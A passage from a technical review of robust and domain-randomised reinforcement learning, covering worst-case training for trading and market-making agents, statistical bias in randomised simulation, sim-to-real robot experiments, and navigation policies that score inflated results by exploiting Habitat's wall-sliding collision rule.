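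The rankings are also uncertain because the paper gives one figure for each configuration, with no spread over repeated training runs. The reported returns probably include some months that were also used for tuning. Abbade and Costa say they kept 2025 for the final evaluation and tuned on earlier data, but the best portfolio agent's total return of 32% and annual return of 19.35% imply a test period of about 1.6 years.

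### Training against the worst case

A designer who doesn't know the right impact coefficient, Y, can train the agent for a range of values. If Y could be anything from 0.5 to 1 in the earlier example of a 12-basis-point signal, an agent that assumes 0.5 orders $6.4 million of shares. It makes $2,560 if Y is 0.5 but loses $2,560 if Y is 1. An agent that prepares for the worst value, 1, orders $1.6 million of shares. It makes $640 if Y is 1 and $1,280 if Y is 0.5, which is half the profit available in that case.

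Robust reinforcement learning applies this idea to every step of a task. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) uses it to prepare agents trained on replayed prices for a market that will respond to their orders. Let P₀(s′ | s, a) be the training simulator's probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A perturbation u raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. Its entries sum to zero, so the new probabilities still sum to one. The uncertainty set U(s, a) contains every perturbation the designer wants to guard against for that state and action.

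The value V(s) of a state is the reward that a policy can expect from there on, with later rewards counting slightly less. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation expresses it through the values of the states that may come next. The worst-case version has one more term:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P₀(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γ min Σ u(s′) V(s′) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The inner sums run over the possible next states, and the minimum runs over all u in U(s, a). The last term moves probability from good next states to bad ones, as far as U(s, a) allows. This lowers the value of actions that could easily turn out badly, so training steers the policy away from them.

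Finding the worst perturbation can be very slow when the set of possible perturbations has an arbitrary shape. For simple shapes, a formula gives the worst perturbation, and the training algorithm only adds a correction to each ordinary update. The agent never has to trade in the perturbed market, so the method can work with recorded prices.

### Why a symmetric set fits market impact badly

Most work on robust reinforcement learning uses a ball, the set of all perturbations up to a certain size. A ball includes equally large perturbations in every direction, but a purchase pushes the price in one direction, up.

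Suppose that a trader who already owns shares buys more. In the simulator, the price then rises with probability 0.25, stays the same with probability 0.5, and falls with probability 0.25. The trader's position is worth 101, 100 or 99 respectively, which averages 100. A ball that allows the probabilities to change by 0.2 in total can move 0.1 from one outcome to another. The worst choice moves 0.1 from "rise" to "fall", which lowers the expected value to 99.8, so the agent trains for a market in which buying makes the price fall on average.

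Ma and Huang replace the ball with an ellipse. A ball contains every point within a given distance of one centre, whereas an ellipse contains every point whose distances to two points, called foci, add up to no more than a given total. One focus can be "no change" and the other the expected market impact, in this example a shift of 0.1 from "fall" to "rise". The two foci are 0.2 apart. If the total is limited to 0.24, the ellipse allows shifts of up to 0.11 towards a rise but only 0.01 towards a fall. The worst case is then worth 99.98, so the penalty is a tenth of the ball's.

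Ma and Huang say that an ellipse can still lead to excessive caution, because its worst member can be worse than the real market. They reason that a smaller set is less likely to contain such a member.

### The elliptic agents in a simulated order book

Ma and Huang trained their agents on prices from May 2021 to May 2022, with a flat cost of 0.1% and no market impact. They then tested the agents on June to December 2022 with impact added. To simulate the impact, they reconstructed the queue of waiting orders and filled each trade at successively worse prices. In one example, buying 100 Amazon shares costs $223.95 per share, while buying 1,000 costs an average of $224.21 per share, about 12 basis points more.

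One set of tests used a single asset at a time, either Meta, Microsoft or SPY (a fund that tracks the S&P 500). The table gives annualised returns, with Sharpe ratios in brackets. The momentum rule is a conventional strategy that bets that recent price movements will continue.

| Asset | Momentum rule | Ordinary learning | Robust, ball | Robust, ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | −7.3% (−0.95) | 44.8% (1.74) | −5.7% (−0.28) | 90.8% (2.48) |
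| Microsoft | 10.6% (1.10) | −23.5% (−1.75) | −15.1% (−0.82) | 24.4% (1.20) |
| SPY | 15.2% (1.69) | −15.5% (−1.64) | 1.1% (0.17) | 19.4% (1.60) |

The elliptic agent had the highest return on all three assets. Ma and Huang also say that it consistently had the highest Sharpe ratio, but the momentum rule's ratio was slightly higher on SPY.

These differences probably have little to do with market impact. The portfolios started at about $100,000, and under the square-root law an order of that size would cost 2 basis points for the $1-billion-a-day share in the earlier example, a fifth of the flat cost. Unless the agents traded very often, the gap between 44.8% and 90.8% must come mainly from which way they bet on the price. Each result also comes from only one run over six months.

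The second experiment tests market impact more directly. Ma and Huang gave agents a portfolio of five funds, increased the amount they traded without retraining them, and compared the final portfolio value with and without market impact at each level. The gap grew sharply for the ordinary agent but stayed small for the elliptic one, up to a volume of about 200 million. The elliptic agent also remained profitable, so it didn't keep the gap small simply by refusing to trade. Abbade and Costa's comparison lacks this kind of perturbation test. The result supports the claim that an agent trained on replayed prices can depend on its orders being small. However, the experiment didn't include an agent trained with a ball, so the improvement may come from robust training in general.

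It is also unclear what the elliptic agent was trained to withstand. Ma and Huang perturbed only the price at which the agent trades. A buyer's worst case is then a higher price, which is also the direction of market impact, so a ball should not have misled the agent in the way the example suggests. The published settings do not describe a usable ellipse. The focus they give for a purchase has entries that sum to −0.9, so every valid perturbation is at least 0.9 away from it, but the sum of distances may be at most 0.0001. No perturbation meets both conditions. Their formula for this type of ellipse, applied to the example of the trader who buys more shares, moves 0.03 of probability towards a rise, although the worst case is a move of 0.01 towards a fall. The code may differ from the text, but based on the published description, the results can't be attributed to the shape of the set.

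Ma and Huang also note that their simulated price impact may be inaccurate for extreme volumes, partly because very large orders can trigger other institutions' momentum strategies and move the price further. Their experiment covers large orders, but they did not test agents that trade more frequently.

### An adversary that sets the market's parameters

An earlier method trains a second agent to find the worst case. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) applied it to a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. *Robust Market Making* (2025) credits Spooner and Savani as the first to train a market maker this way.

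The market maker earns the difference between its buying and selling prices, but it loses money if it has a large holding when the price falls. Three parameters describe the market: the price's drift, the rate at which other traders' orders arrive, and how quickly the chance of a trade declines as the market maker's offers become less attractive. Spooner and Savani trained some agents with all three fixed and others with values drawn at random from set ranges for each episode. For a third group, an adversary chose the values from the same ranges at every step, and its reward was the market maker's loss.

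They then tested every agent in the fixed market, where the adversary's worst cases never occur.

| Training | Mean final wealth | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Random parameters | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary controls order arrivals only | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 |
| Adversary controls drift only | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |
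| Fixed parameters, small penalty for holdings | 66.1 | 7.4 | 8.94 |

In Spooner and Savani's model, an adversary that controlled the price drift learned to push the price down whenever the market maker owned shares and up whenever it had sold shares it did not own. The market maker responded by keeping its holdings close to zero. An adversary that controlled only order arrivals could do little except make trades less frequent, and training against it did not help. Worst-case training protects against an error only if the adversary, or the uncertainty set, can produce that error. The market maker's own trades never move the price in this model, so the adversary could not have prepared the market maker for market impact.

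A simpler remedy, a small penalty for large holdings with no adversary, achieved most of the benefit. It cut the standard deviation to 7.4 and lowered average wealth less than the adversary did (last row of the table).

### How much profit caution costs

A common objection to worst-case training is that it makes agents too cautious to earn much, and the evidence for this is mixed. In Spooner and Savani's experiment, the full adversary reduced average wealth by 3% and its standard deviation by 44%, a trade-off most traders would accept. The evidence for the objection is stronger with Ma and Huang's ball. The agent trained with it lost money on Meta while the ordinary agent gained 20% in six months, but it did better than the ordinary agent on Microsoft and SPY.

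In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) tested the 2020 method in markets where trades move the price and orders can arrive in bursts. On their main measure, the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, adversarial training beat training on random parameters in only 9 of 19 test markets.

In the full results, the agent trained on random parameters won in all five markets with a downward drift and lost in all six with an upward drift. It tended to end with a negative holding, which gains when prices fall. In the eight markets without drift, adversarial training won all three that included price impact and lost all five that did not. The margins were mostly small. With moderate impact and no bursts, for example, the worst tenth averaged 6.8 after adversarial training and 6.2 after training on random parameters. In the standard market without impact,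 the figures were 8.2 and 9.4.

Yang and Xu's four agents may not have finished learning, though. In the standard market, the best possible quotes would earn about 69 on average according to the model's formula, and Spooner and Savani's agents came close to that. Yang and Xu's earned between 15 and 27, and the agent trained on exactly that market earned the least. Poor training could explain differences that look like the effects of caution.

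Yang and Xu also trained a version with a memory of recent events and an adversary that controlled the price impact and the bursts as well. This version beat random training in 18 of the 19 markets. They did not give the same memory to an agent trained on random parameters, so the improvement may come more from the memory than from the adversary.

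## Friction and mass: policies trained on randomised parameters

Domain randomisation, which Spooner and Savani used for some of their market makers, is also common in robotics, where researchers often can't measure friction or mass precisely. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) proposes a way to decide when a policy has trained on enough different simulated worlds. The method is based on the statistical result that the best policy for a limited sample of worlds appears to perform better on that sample than it does across the full range.

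### An average over many worlds

Domain randomisation draws new parameters θ for each episode. It maximises the average of the return J(π, θ), rather than its value at the nominal parameters or in the worst case:

J(π) = E[J(π, θ)].

Suppose friction on the bend is 0.9 in 95% of the training worlds and 0.6 in the other 5%. A car that drives at 21.0 m/s leaves the road in one episode out of 20. If the penalty for a crash is 50, its average return is 0.95 × 21.0 − 0.05 × 50 = 17.5. A car that drives slowly enough for both surfaces averages slightly less, 17.1, so training favours the car that sometimes crashes. If the penalty is 100, the faster car averages only 15.0 and training favours the slower one. Randomisation penalises a policy for relying on high friction, but only in proportion to how often low friction occurs in training and how large the penalty is for the resulting failure.

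### The simulation optimisation bias

A training algorithm can't try every possible world. It samples n sets of parameters and maximises the average return over the sample,

Ĵₙ(π) = [J(π, θ₁) + … + J(π, θₙ)] / n.

For a policy chosen in advance, this estimate is correct on average. But training chooses a policy because its estimate is high, and some of that height is luck. Let π* be the policy with the highest true average. On any sample, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for π*:

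max Ĵₙ(π) ≥ Ĵₙ(π*).

Now average both sides over all possible samples. Since π* does not depend on the sample, the right-hand side becomes its true average return:

E[max Ĵₙ(π)] ≥ J(π*) = max J(π).

Muratore and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the simulation optimisation bias. They build on Hobbs and Hepenstal, who proved in 1989 that linear optimisation is biased in the same direction when its inputs contain errors.

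The bias grows with the number of policies an algorithm can choose from. Suppose every policy has a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of 10 policies then appears to be worth about 1.5, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If the algorithm averages each estimate over 25 worlds, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 and the best of 1,000 appears to be worth only 0.65. (Real policies train on the same sampled worlds, so their errors are partly shared and the bias is usually smaller.)

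In the bend example, the bias comes from samples with too few slippery roads. With a crash penalty of 100, the best policy drives at 17.1 m/s. But a sample of 10 worlds has a 60% chance of containing no slippery road, and the car then learns to drive at 21.0 m/s. Its estimated return is 21.0, although its true average is 15.0. Averaged over all possible samples, the highest estimated return is 2.3 above the highest true return that any policy can achieve. With 100 worlds, this bias falls to about 0.25.

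Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected bias never increases as more worlds are sampled. A policy's average performance over n + 1 worlds equals the mean of its averages over the n + 1 smaller samples that each leave out one world. No single policy can do better on those smaller samples than the best policy for each.

Their example puts a person in a vertical catapult, on Mars with probability 0.3 and on Venus with probability 0.7. The person must set the spring without knowing the planet, so that the expected height of the flight is as low as possible. In a recalculation from their parameters, the best setting gives an average height of 30.1 m. The setting that is best for 30 random draws of the planet appears to give 29.2 m but actually gives 31.1 m. The bias of 0.9 m, from 29.2 m to 30.1 m, accounts for about half of this 1.9 m difference. The other 1.0 m arises because the chosen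 setting is worse than the best one.

### Deciding when to stop training

The bias can't be computed without knowing the best policy. Muratore and colleagues' algorithm, SPOTA, instead estimates a trained candidate's optimality gap, J(π*) − J(candidate), which is how much less return the candidate earns than the best policy.

1. Draw some sets of parameters at random (five in the first round) and train a candidate policy on them.
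2. Draw new parameters and train a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate. Do this 20 times, with different parameters each time.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the worlds on which that reference policy trained, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. Subtract the candidate's return from the reference policy's.
4. If the result is negative, look for a better policy among the other references. If there is none, count the gap as zero.
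5. Average the gaps, then resample them 1,000 times to find an upper 95% confidence bound on the average.
6. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of worlds and return to step 1.

The comparison favours the reference policies because they trained on the worlds used for it and the candidate did not. If the reference policies are the best possible for their worlds, the estimated gap is too large on average by exactly the simulation optimisation bias, so the rule tends to stop too late. A comparison on the candidate's own training worlds would favour the candidate.

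In practice, reinforcement learning often settles on a policy that is far from the best. If all 20 reference policies are poor, even a poor candidate's gap looks small. Muratore and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation. The method also requires a lot of simulation. With their settings, four-fifths of the sampled worlds serve only to train reference policies.

### Tests on a ball and a pendulum

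Muratore and colleagues tried the method on two laboratory machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They randomised about 20 parameters for the Ball-Balancer. The friction between ball and plate varied by a factor of 40, and the delay between a command and its effect ranged up to 60 milliseconds.

At the end of training, the upper bound on the optimality gap was 46 for the Ball-Balancer and 55 for the Cart-Pole. These bounds are between 2% and 6% of the highest possible return, depending on whether one discounts later rewards as the training algorithm did.

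A perturbation test compared SPOTA with a policy trained only at the nominal parameters and with EPOpt, an earlier method that randomises parameters but concentrates on the worst outcomes. The test changed one simulator parameter at a time and ran each policy 360 times at each value. The nominal policy was more sensitive to changes in ball mass, friction and delay than the two randomised policies. EPOpt had a somewhat lower return at the nominal values but a higher return in difficult conditions, such as low friction. Changing the radius of the gear that drives the cart made little difference to any of the policies.

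The difference was much larger on the real machines. The nominal policies had solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they succeeded in only 2 of 40 Ball-Balancer runs and none of 10 Cart-Pole runs. The policies trained with randomisation succeeded in most cases.

This is good evidence for randomisation but not much evidence for the stopping rule, because EPOpt transferred to the real machines without that rule. It also doesn't show what the nominal policies had exploited, if anything. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the Ball-Balancer policies exploited the friction value. They suggest testing this by training several policies, each at a different nominal friction, but did not do so because checking every parameter this way would take too long.

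On the Cart-Pole, all the policies did noticeably worse than in simulation. Muratore and colleagues blame a worn plastic gear, whose effects the simulator did not include. The confidence bound does not cover such effects, since it applies only to worlds drawn from the training distribution. It also does not cover a badly placed training range. More sampling reduces the statistical bias but does not correct an optimistic range. If every training world on the bend had friction between 0.85 and 0.95, the car would still drive at about 20.4 m/s even with 10,000 samples, too fast for a road with friction 0.7.

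### A gripper outside its training range

A policy may still work with parameters that were not used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Pivoting Task* (2017), Antonova, Cruciani and colleagues trained a policy for a Baxter robot to turn a tool between two fingers. The robot swings its arm so that inertia rotates the tool, and loosens or tightens its grip to let the tool slip or stop. The outcome depends on the friction at the fingertips, which is hard to measure. The researchers estimated this friction for one tool, varied the estimate by up to 10% during training, and added random delays of up to 10% to the robot's movements.

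They then ran the policy, unchanged, in simulations with very different friction. At changes of 250% to 500%, it still brought the tool to within 3° of the target angle in about 40% of episodes. (Friction can't fall by more than 100%, so these are either increases or factors of 2.5 to 5.)

On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 28 of 30 trials with the first tool. With a second tool, which was 27% heavier and whose friction nobody had estimated, it succeeded in 25 of 30. In one pair of example runs, it took about 10 seconds with the second tool and 5 with the first.

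The policy probably tolerates wrong friction values partly because it receives the tool's current angle at every step. If the tool slips less than expected, the robot can swing again. Antonova and colleagues did not test a policy trained without the 10% variation, so the contribution of randomisation is unknown. A 40% success rate shows that the policy still depended on friction to some extent.

### How wide the range should be

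A wider parameter range covers more possible simulator errors, but it can also include impossible tasks. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) trained a robot to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. When the sizes of the peg, rope and box varied widely, many simulated tasks had no solution because the peg was too large for the hole or the rope was too short. A policy learns little from such tasks, since it fails whatever it does.

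Even a range without impossible tasks can be too wide to learn from. Chebotar and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer while they varied the sideways position of the cabinet. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the arm learned to open it. With larger deviations, up to 10 cm, the arm reached the handle but did not pull the drawer open. They called these policies too conservative. But each policy trained for only 200 iterations, so some may have needed more time.

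Their solution was to start with a narrow distribution and adjust it with data from the real robot. In each round, they trained a policy, ran it three times on the robot, and ran it in thousands of simulations with different parameters. An algorithm then shifted the distribution by a limited amount towards the parameters that best reproduced the real movements. After two rounds, the robot swung the peg into the hole in 90% of 20 trials. A second robot opened a real drawer in all 20 trials after one round. Before the adjustment, it had pushed so hard against the handle with one finger that its gripper opened.

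During the adjustment, the average friction of the drawer handle in the simulator rose from 0.001 to 2.13. The new value is not necessarily correct, because errors in different parameters can cancel out. Chebotar and colleagues saw this in the robot's joints, where more damping could make up for too much flexibility.

*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayRn, which adjusts the distribution without comparing simulated and real movements. It trains a policy on each of several distributions and measures each policy's return on the real machine. A statistical model then predicts the real return from the mean and variance of each parameter and suggests which distribution to try next. The aim is a better policy, so the simulator does not have to become more accurate. In a simulated test with known masses, the search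 still ended within 1% of one true mass and 4% of the other.

The BayRn experiments used a pendulum that had to swing up and balance, and a robot arm that had to swing a ball into a cup. Each method produced 20 policies, and each policy ran five times on the real machine. Policies trained at the nominal parameter values solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the hardware.

On the pendulum, the median policy succeeded with BayRn, with the method of Chebotar and colleagues, and with a fixed distribution. Results varied most with the fixed distribution. The researchers had picked its means and variances at random from the permitted ranges, so the spread gives some idea of the risk of guessing these values.

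The method of Chebotar and colleagues sometimes moved to extreme parameters that produced a useless policy, and the poor data from that policy made the next adjustment worse. BayRn also did better than the fixed distribution on the ball-and-cup task, where the other adaptive method could not run because the robot recorded no movements.

The pendulum masses and lengths that BayRn selected were all within 5% of the nominal values. The researchers believe that such small differences explain why the nominal policies failed. This is uncertain because BayRn selected the values based on the return of the resulting policies. Unmodelled effects could also have caused the failures, and random variation in training could have helped policies cope with those effects.

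### When randomisation is close to optimal

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which randomisation is nearly as good as knowing the true parameters. They measured the gap between the randomised policy's real-world return and the best possible real-world return. This gap differs from the sim-to-real gap of Aljalbout and colleagues, which can be zero for an overcautious policy.

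Their results require several conditions:

- One of the simulated worlds matches the real world exactly.
- The policy has a memory, so it can use what happened earlier in the episode to work out which world it is in.
- In every world, it is possible to get from any state to any other within a limited average time.
- The set of worlds is finite, or the worlds vary smoothly enough.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average return over all the worlds, each of which is equally likely.

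Under these conditions, the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, H, in an episode. If there are finitely many worlds and they differ clearly from each other, the gap grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H. The total return can grow in proportion to H, so the gap per step becomes negligible in long episodes. Most of the gap builds up early, while the policy is still identifying its world.

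The third condition excludes many of the cases where a wrong parameter is most dangerous. A car that leaves the road on the bend can't return to it and use what it has learned about the grip. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. The policies for the Ball-Balancer, the Cart-Pole and the pivoting gripper had no memory, so their success on hardware does not confirm the theory.

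### Randomisation alongside a conventional controller

The width of the range remains a practical problem in recent work. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) describes controllers trained for a test bench that imitates a car's powertrain. When the driving force changes suddenly, small gaps between the moving parts, known as backlash, let the parts separate and then collide, which causes vibration. The researchers varied two masses, three damping coefficients and the size of the gap by up to 50% in either direction.

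The experiment compared three controllers: a policy trained on randomised parameters, a conventional controller designed for the nominal parameters, and a combination in which the conventional controller supplied most of the command and a randomised policy added a limited correction. The table gives the tracking error of each, where lower is better. The extreme simulations set every parameter to one end of its range.

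| Controller | Nominal simulation | Random simulations | Extreme simulations | Bench, 5 mm gap | Bench, 7.5 mm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.69 | 2.03 | 3.60 | 0.74 | 1.12 |
| Conventional | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Randomised policy | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Combined | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

On its own, the randomised policy beat the conventional controller only in the extreme simulations. Its error was 66% higher than the conventional controller's at the nominal parameters and about 50% higher on the bench. The combined controller had the lowest error on the bench, but with the larger gap it beat the conventional controller by only 2%.

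The combination probably helped because the policy no longer had to learn the whole task. Once in the bench test, for example, the policy slowed the motor just before the parts collided, while the conventional controller was still pushing. Limiting the correction also gives some protection against a bad policy. Yonezawa and colleagues prove that the vibration stays below a level they can calculate in advance, provided the errors in the nominal model are also bounded.

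They suspect that their range was too wide. They can't confirm this, because they did not train a policy on a narrower range, and 500 episodes may have been too few for the randomised policy to learn the task by itself. They attribute some of the remaining error on the bench to motor friction and irregular spring behaviour. They randomised neither, so a wider range would not have prepared the policy for them.

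## Indoor navigation: robots that learned to slide along walls

A designer can train a policy on a range of values for friction or mass, but other parts of a simulator are rules that are either on or off. In Habitat, a simulator of building interiors from Facebook AI Research, one such rule let a robot that drove into a wall slide along it. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that policies used this rule to take routes that a real robot can't follow, and they measured how badly it distorted comparisons between policies.

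### The task and the collision rule

In the task, PointNav, a robot starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point given as a distance and a direction. It has no map. At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn 30° left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal. The usual score is SPL, which stands for "success weighted by path length". A failed episode scores zero. A successful one scores

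length of the shortest route / distance travelled,

up to a maximum of 1. A robot that takes 12 m to cover a 9 m route scores 0.75.

In the 2019 version of Habitat, a robot that drove into an obstacle slid along it. Suppose a robot is following a wall with its heading angled 15° into the wall, which can happen when every turn is 30°. A 25 cm forward command pushes it into the wall, but it still advances 25 × cos 15° ≈ 24 cm. A real robot's bump sensors would stop it on contact.

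Sliding also made some routes look shorter than they were, because Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to finish. If a robot slides 15 cm along one side of a box and 10 cm along the next, that line is only 18 cm long and passes through the box. Kadian and colleagues report paths that were "better than optimal" for this reason.

The rule was deliberate, unlike the engine faults that allowed some other exploits. Video games use it because it makes a character easier to steer, and several other navigation simulators had it on by default.

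### Nine policies in a room and in its scan

Kadian and colleagues trained nine policies in Habitat, each for 500 million steps. Three used a depth camera, three used a colour camera, and three used a colour camera with software that estimated depth. For each type of sensor, one policy trained with sliding and exact movements. The other two trained without sliding and with random errors in their movements, one at half strength and one at full strength.

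The real robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine, in a room of 6.5 by 10 m. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. Every policy then attempted the same five routes per layout, three times each, in both the room and the scan. This produced 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated runs.

### Scoring a simulator by correlation

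The researchers judged the simulator by whether policies that did better in it also did better on the robot. Their measure is the Pearson correlation between simulated scores s and real scores r across policies:

correlation = Σ(s − s̄)(r − r̄) / √[ Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(r − r̄)² ],

where s̄ and r̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if the simulated scores give no linear guide to the real ones. Here are success rates for four invented policies in two invented simulators.

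| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| B | 70% | 98% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 94% | 40% |
| D | 30% | 96% | 30% |

For simulator X, the correlation is 40 / √(8 × 2,000) = 0.32. For simulator Y, it is 1,800 / √(1,700 × 2,000) = 0.98. A team that relied on X would choose policy B, even though policy A performs better on the robot.

Errors that affect every policy equally don't lower the correlation. A simulator that understated every success rate by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1. The measure therefore complements the sim-to-real gap, which is calculated for one policy at a time. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a low correlation is a problem even when policies do well on the real robot, because nobody can tell from the simulator whether a change will help.

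### Switching sliding off

With the 2019 collision rule, all but one of the nine policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL.

Kadian and colleagues then ran the same policies, without retraining, under 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off at each of eleven levels of movement noise. The highest correlations, 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, came with sliding off and no noise. The 2019 setting also had no noise, so the improvement came entirely from turning sliding off. The number of policy pairs that the simulator put in the wrong order by SPL fell from nine to five out of 36.

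The table gives the SPL of each policy.

| Sensor | Training | Real robot | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
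| Estimated depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | No sliding, half noise | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | No sliding, full noise | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | Sliding, no noise | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The clearest example of the distortion is the estimated-depth policy trained with sliding, which tied for second in the simulator with sliding on but came sixth on the robot.

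### Exploitation or an easier task

This is stronger evidence of exploitation than most perturbation tests provide. In the friction tests on race cars, nobody knew how much of the failure was due to poor driving in general. Here only the sliding rule changed, while the policies, routes and real results stayed the same, so any extra score with sliding on must come from that rule. Sliding is also clearly the wrong setting, because the real robot stops when it hits something.

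But six of the nine policies had trained without sliding, and most of them also scored higher with it on. They can't have learned to depend on it, so part of the extra score comes from the task being easier. Averaging the table's figures helps separate this effect from exploitation. With sliding on, simulated SPL exceeded real SPL by 0.16 for the three policies trained with sliding and by 0.08 for the other six. With sliding off, it was about 0.05 too low for both groups. The larger gap for the sliding-trained policies is consistent with exploitation, though there were only three of them and the groups also differed in training noise.

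The three policies trained with sliding had a mean SPL of 0.61 on the robot, against 0.55 for the other six. These averages don't show that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", as Kadian and colleagues write. Sliding more clearly reduced the simulator's value as a test.

A later experiment separates reliance on sliding from task difficulty more directly. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) trained simulated robots to find the place shown in a photograph. They trained two types of agent, each with sliding on and with sliding off. One type used a small neural network trained only on the navigation task. The other, DEBiT, started with a vision network already trained to estimate the relative position of two camera views. The table shows their success rates.

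| Training | Test | Small network | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | Sliding on | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Sliding on | Sliding off | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Sliding on, then off | Sliding off | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Sliding off | Sliding off | 31.7% | 81.7% |

DEBiT lost 31 points when it could no longer slide. An agent trained without sliding scored 81.7%, so the harder task explains only about 9 of those points. The other 22 reflect what DEBiT learned, or failed to learn, while it could slide. In many of the failed runs, it got stuck against an obstacle far from the goal.

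With the small network, the agent trained with sliding surprisingly beat the one trained without it by 23 points under the realistic rule. Monaci and colleagues think the second agent got stuck so often that it rarely saw the goal up close and never learned to recognise it. A wrong rule can therefore help early training by making the task learnable. Chebotar and colleagues' robots similarly needed a range without too many impossible tasks. Further training with sliding off then removed some of the agent's dependence on sliding.

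### What nine policies and one room leave open

With only nine policies, both correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18 and 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. The intervals overlap, but the overlap understates the evidence for a difference because both correlations use the same real results.

A single policy can also change the SPL correlation substantially. Without the estimated-depth policy trained at half noise, the correlation recalculated from the table rises from 0.61 to 0.79 with sliding on, and from 0.87 to 0.91 with sliding off. Turning sliding off still improves the correlation, but by 0.12 instead of 0.26.

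The success figures are also fragile because each policy made only 45 simulated runs, so one run is worth 2.2 percentage points. When nearly every policy succeeds almost every time, a few runs determine their ranking. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns of a similar instability when real success rates are close together. It recommends rank-based measures, including one that penalises putting two policies in the wrong order more heavily when the real difference between them is large.

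Kadian and colleagues also picked the best of 22 settings using the same policies and room they used to report the result. This favours settings that do well by chance, just as training on a small sample of worlds favours policies that do well by chance. The bias is probably modest because the winning setting differs from the original in only one rule, which there was a physical reason to change. Still, they did not test the setting on new policies, another robot or a second real room. The correlation also depends on the quality of the scan. Deleting 5% of the triangles in the 3D model reduced the correlation by 23%.

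### Sliding after 2020

In response to the finding, Habitat's annual competition, AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), switched sliding off, removed the robot's perfect position sensor and added noise to its movements and cameras. The winning PointNav entry reached the goal in 28% of episodes. Because several things changed at once, the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from turning off sliding. The movement noise came from the same LoCoBot measurements that Kadian and colleagues had used, even though their best correlation was without noise.

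AI Habitat (2021) kept the previous year's task rules, except that it tilted the PointNav camera. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) also disabled sliding for the related task of finding an object, such as a chair. But sliding remained an option in the simulator, and Monaci and colleagues report that it is still on by default. Most of the navigation code they examined turned it off. The small network in the table above is a recent method that left it on, and they attribute its success mostly to sliding.

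Sliding also remained in one of the two main benchmarks where robots follow written directions, such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table". According to *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022), R2R-CE allows sliding and RxR-CE forbids it. In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), Pham, Luong and Le ran six published agents on 1,839 R2R-CE episodes, first with sliding and then without. Success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. OmniNav, which ranked first with sliding, fell from 67.5% to 31.4% and dropped to third. Of the papers they surveyed that report standard results on such benchmarks, only three state whether they allowed sliding.

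Pham and colleagues also compared individual episodes. Depending on the agent, 44% to 91% of the successful runs that had touched an obstacle failed once sliding was turned off, compared with 11% to 42% of those that had not. The runs without contact never triggered the collision rule, so their failures presumably reflect chance differences between runs and give a baseline for the others.

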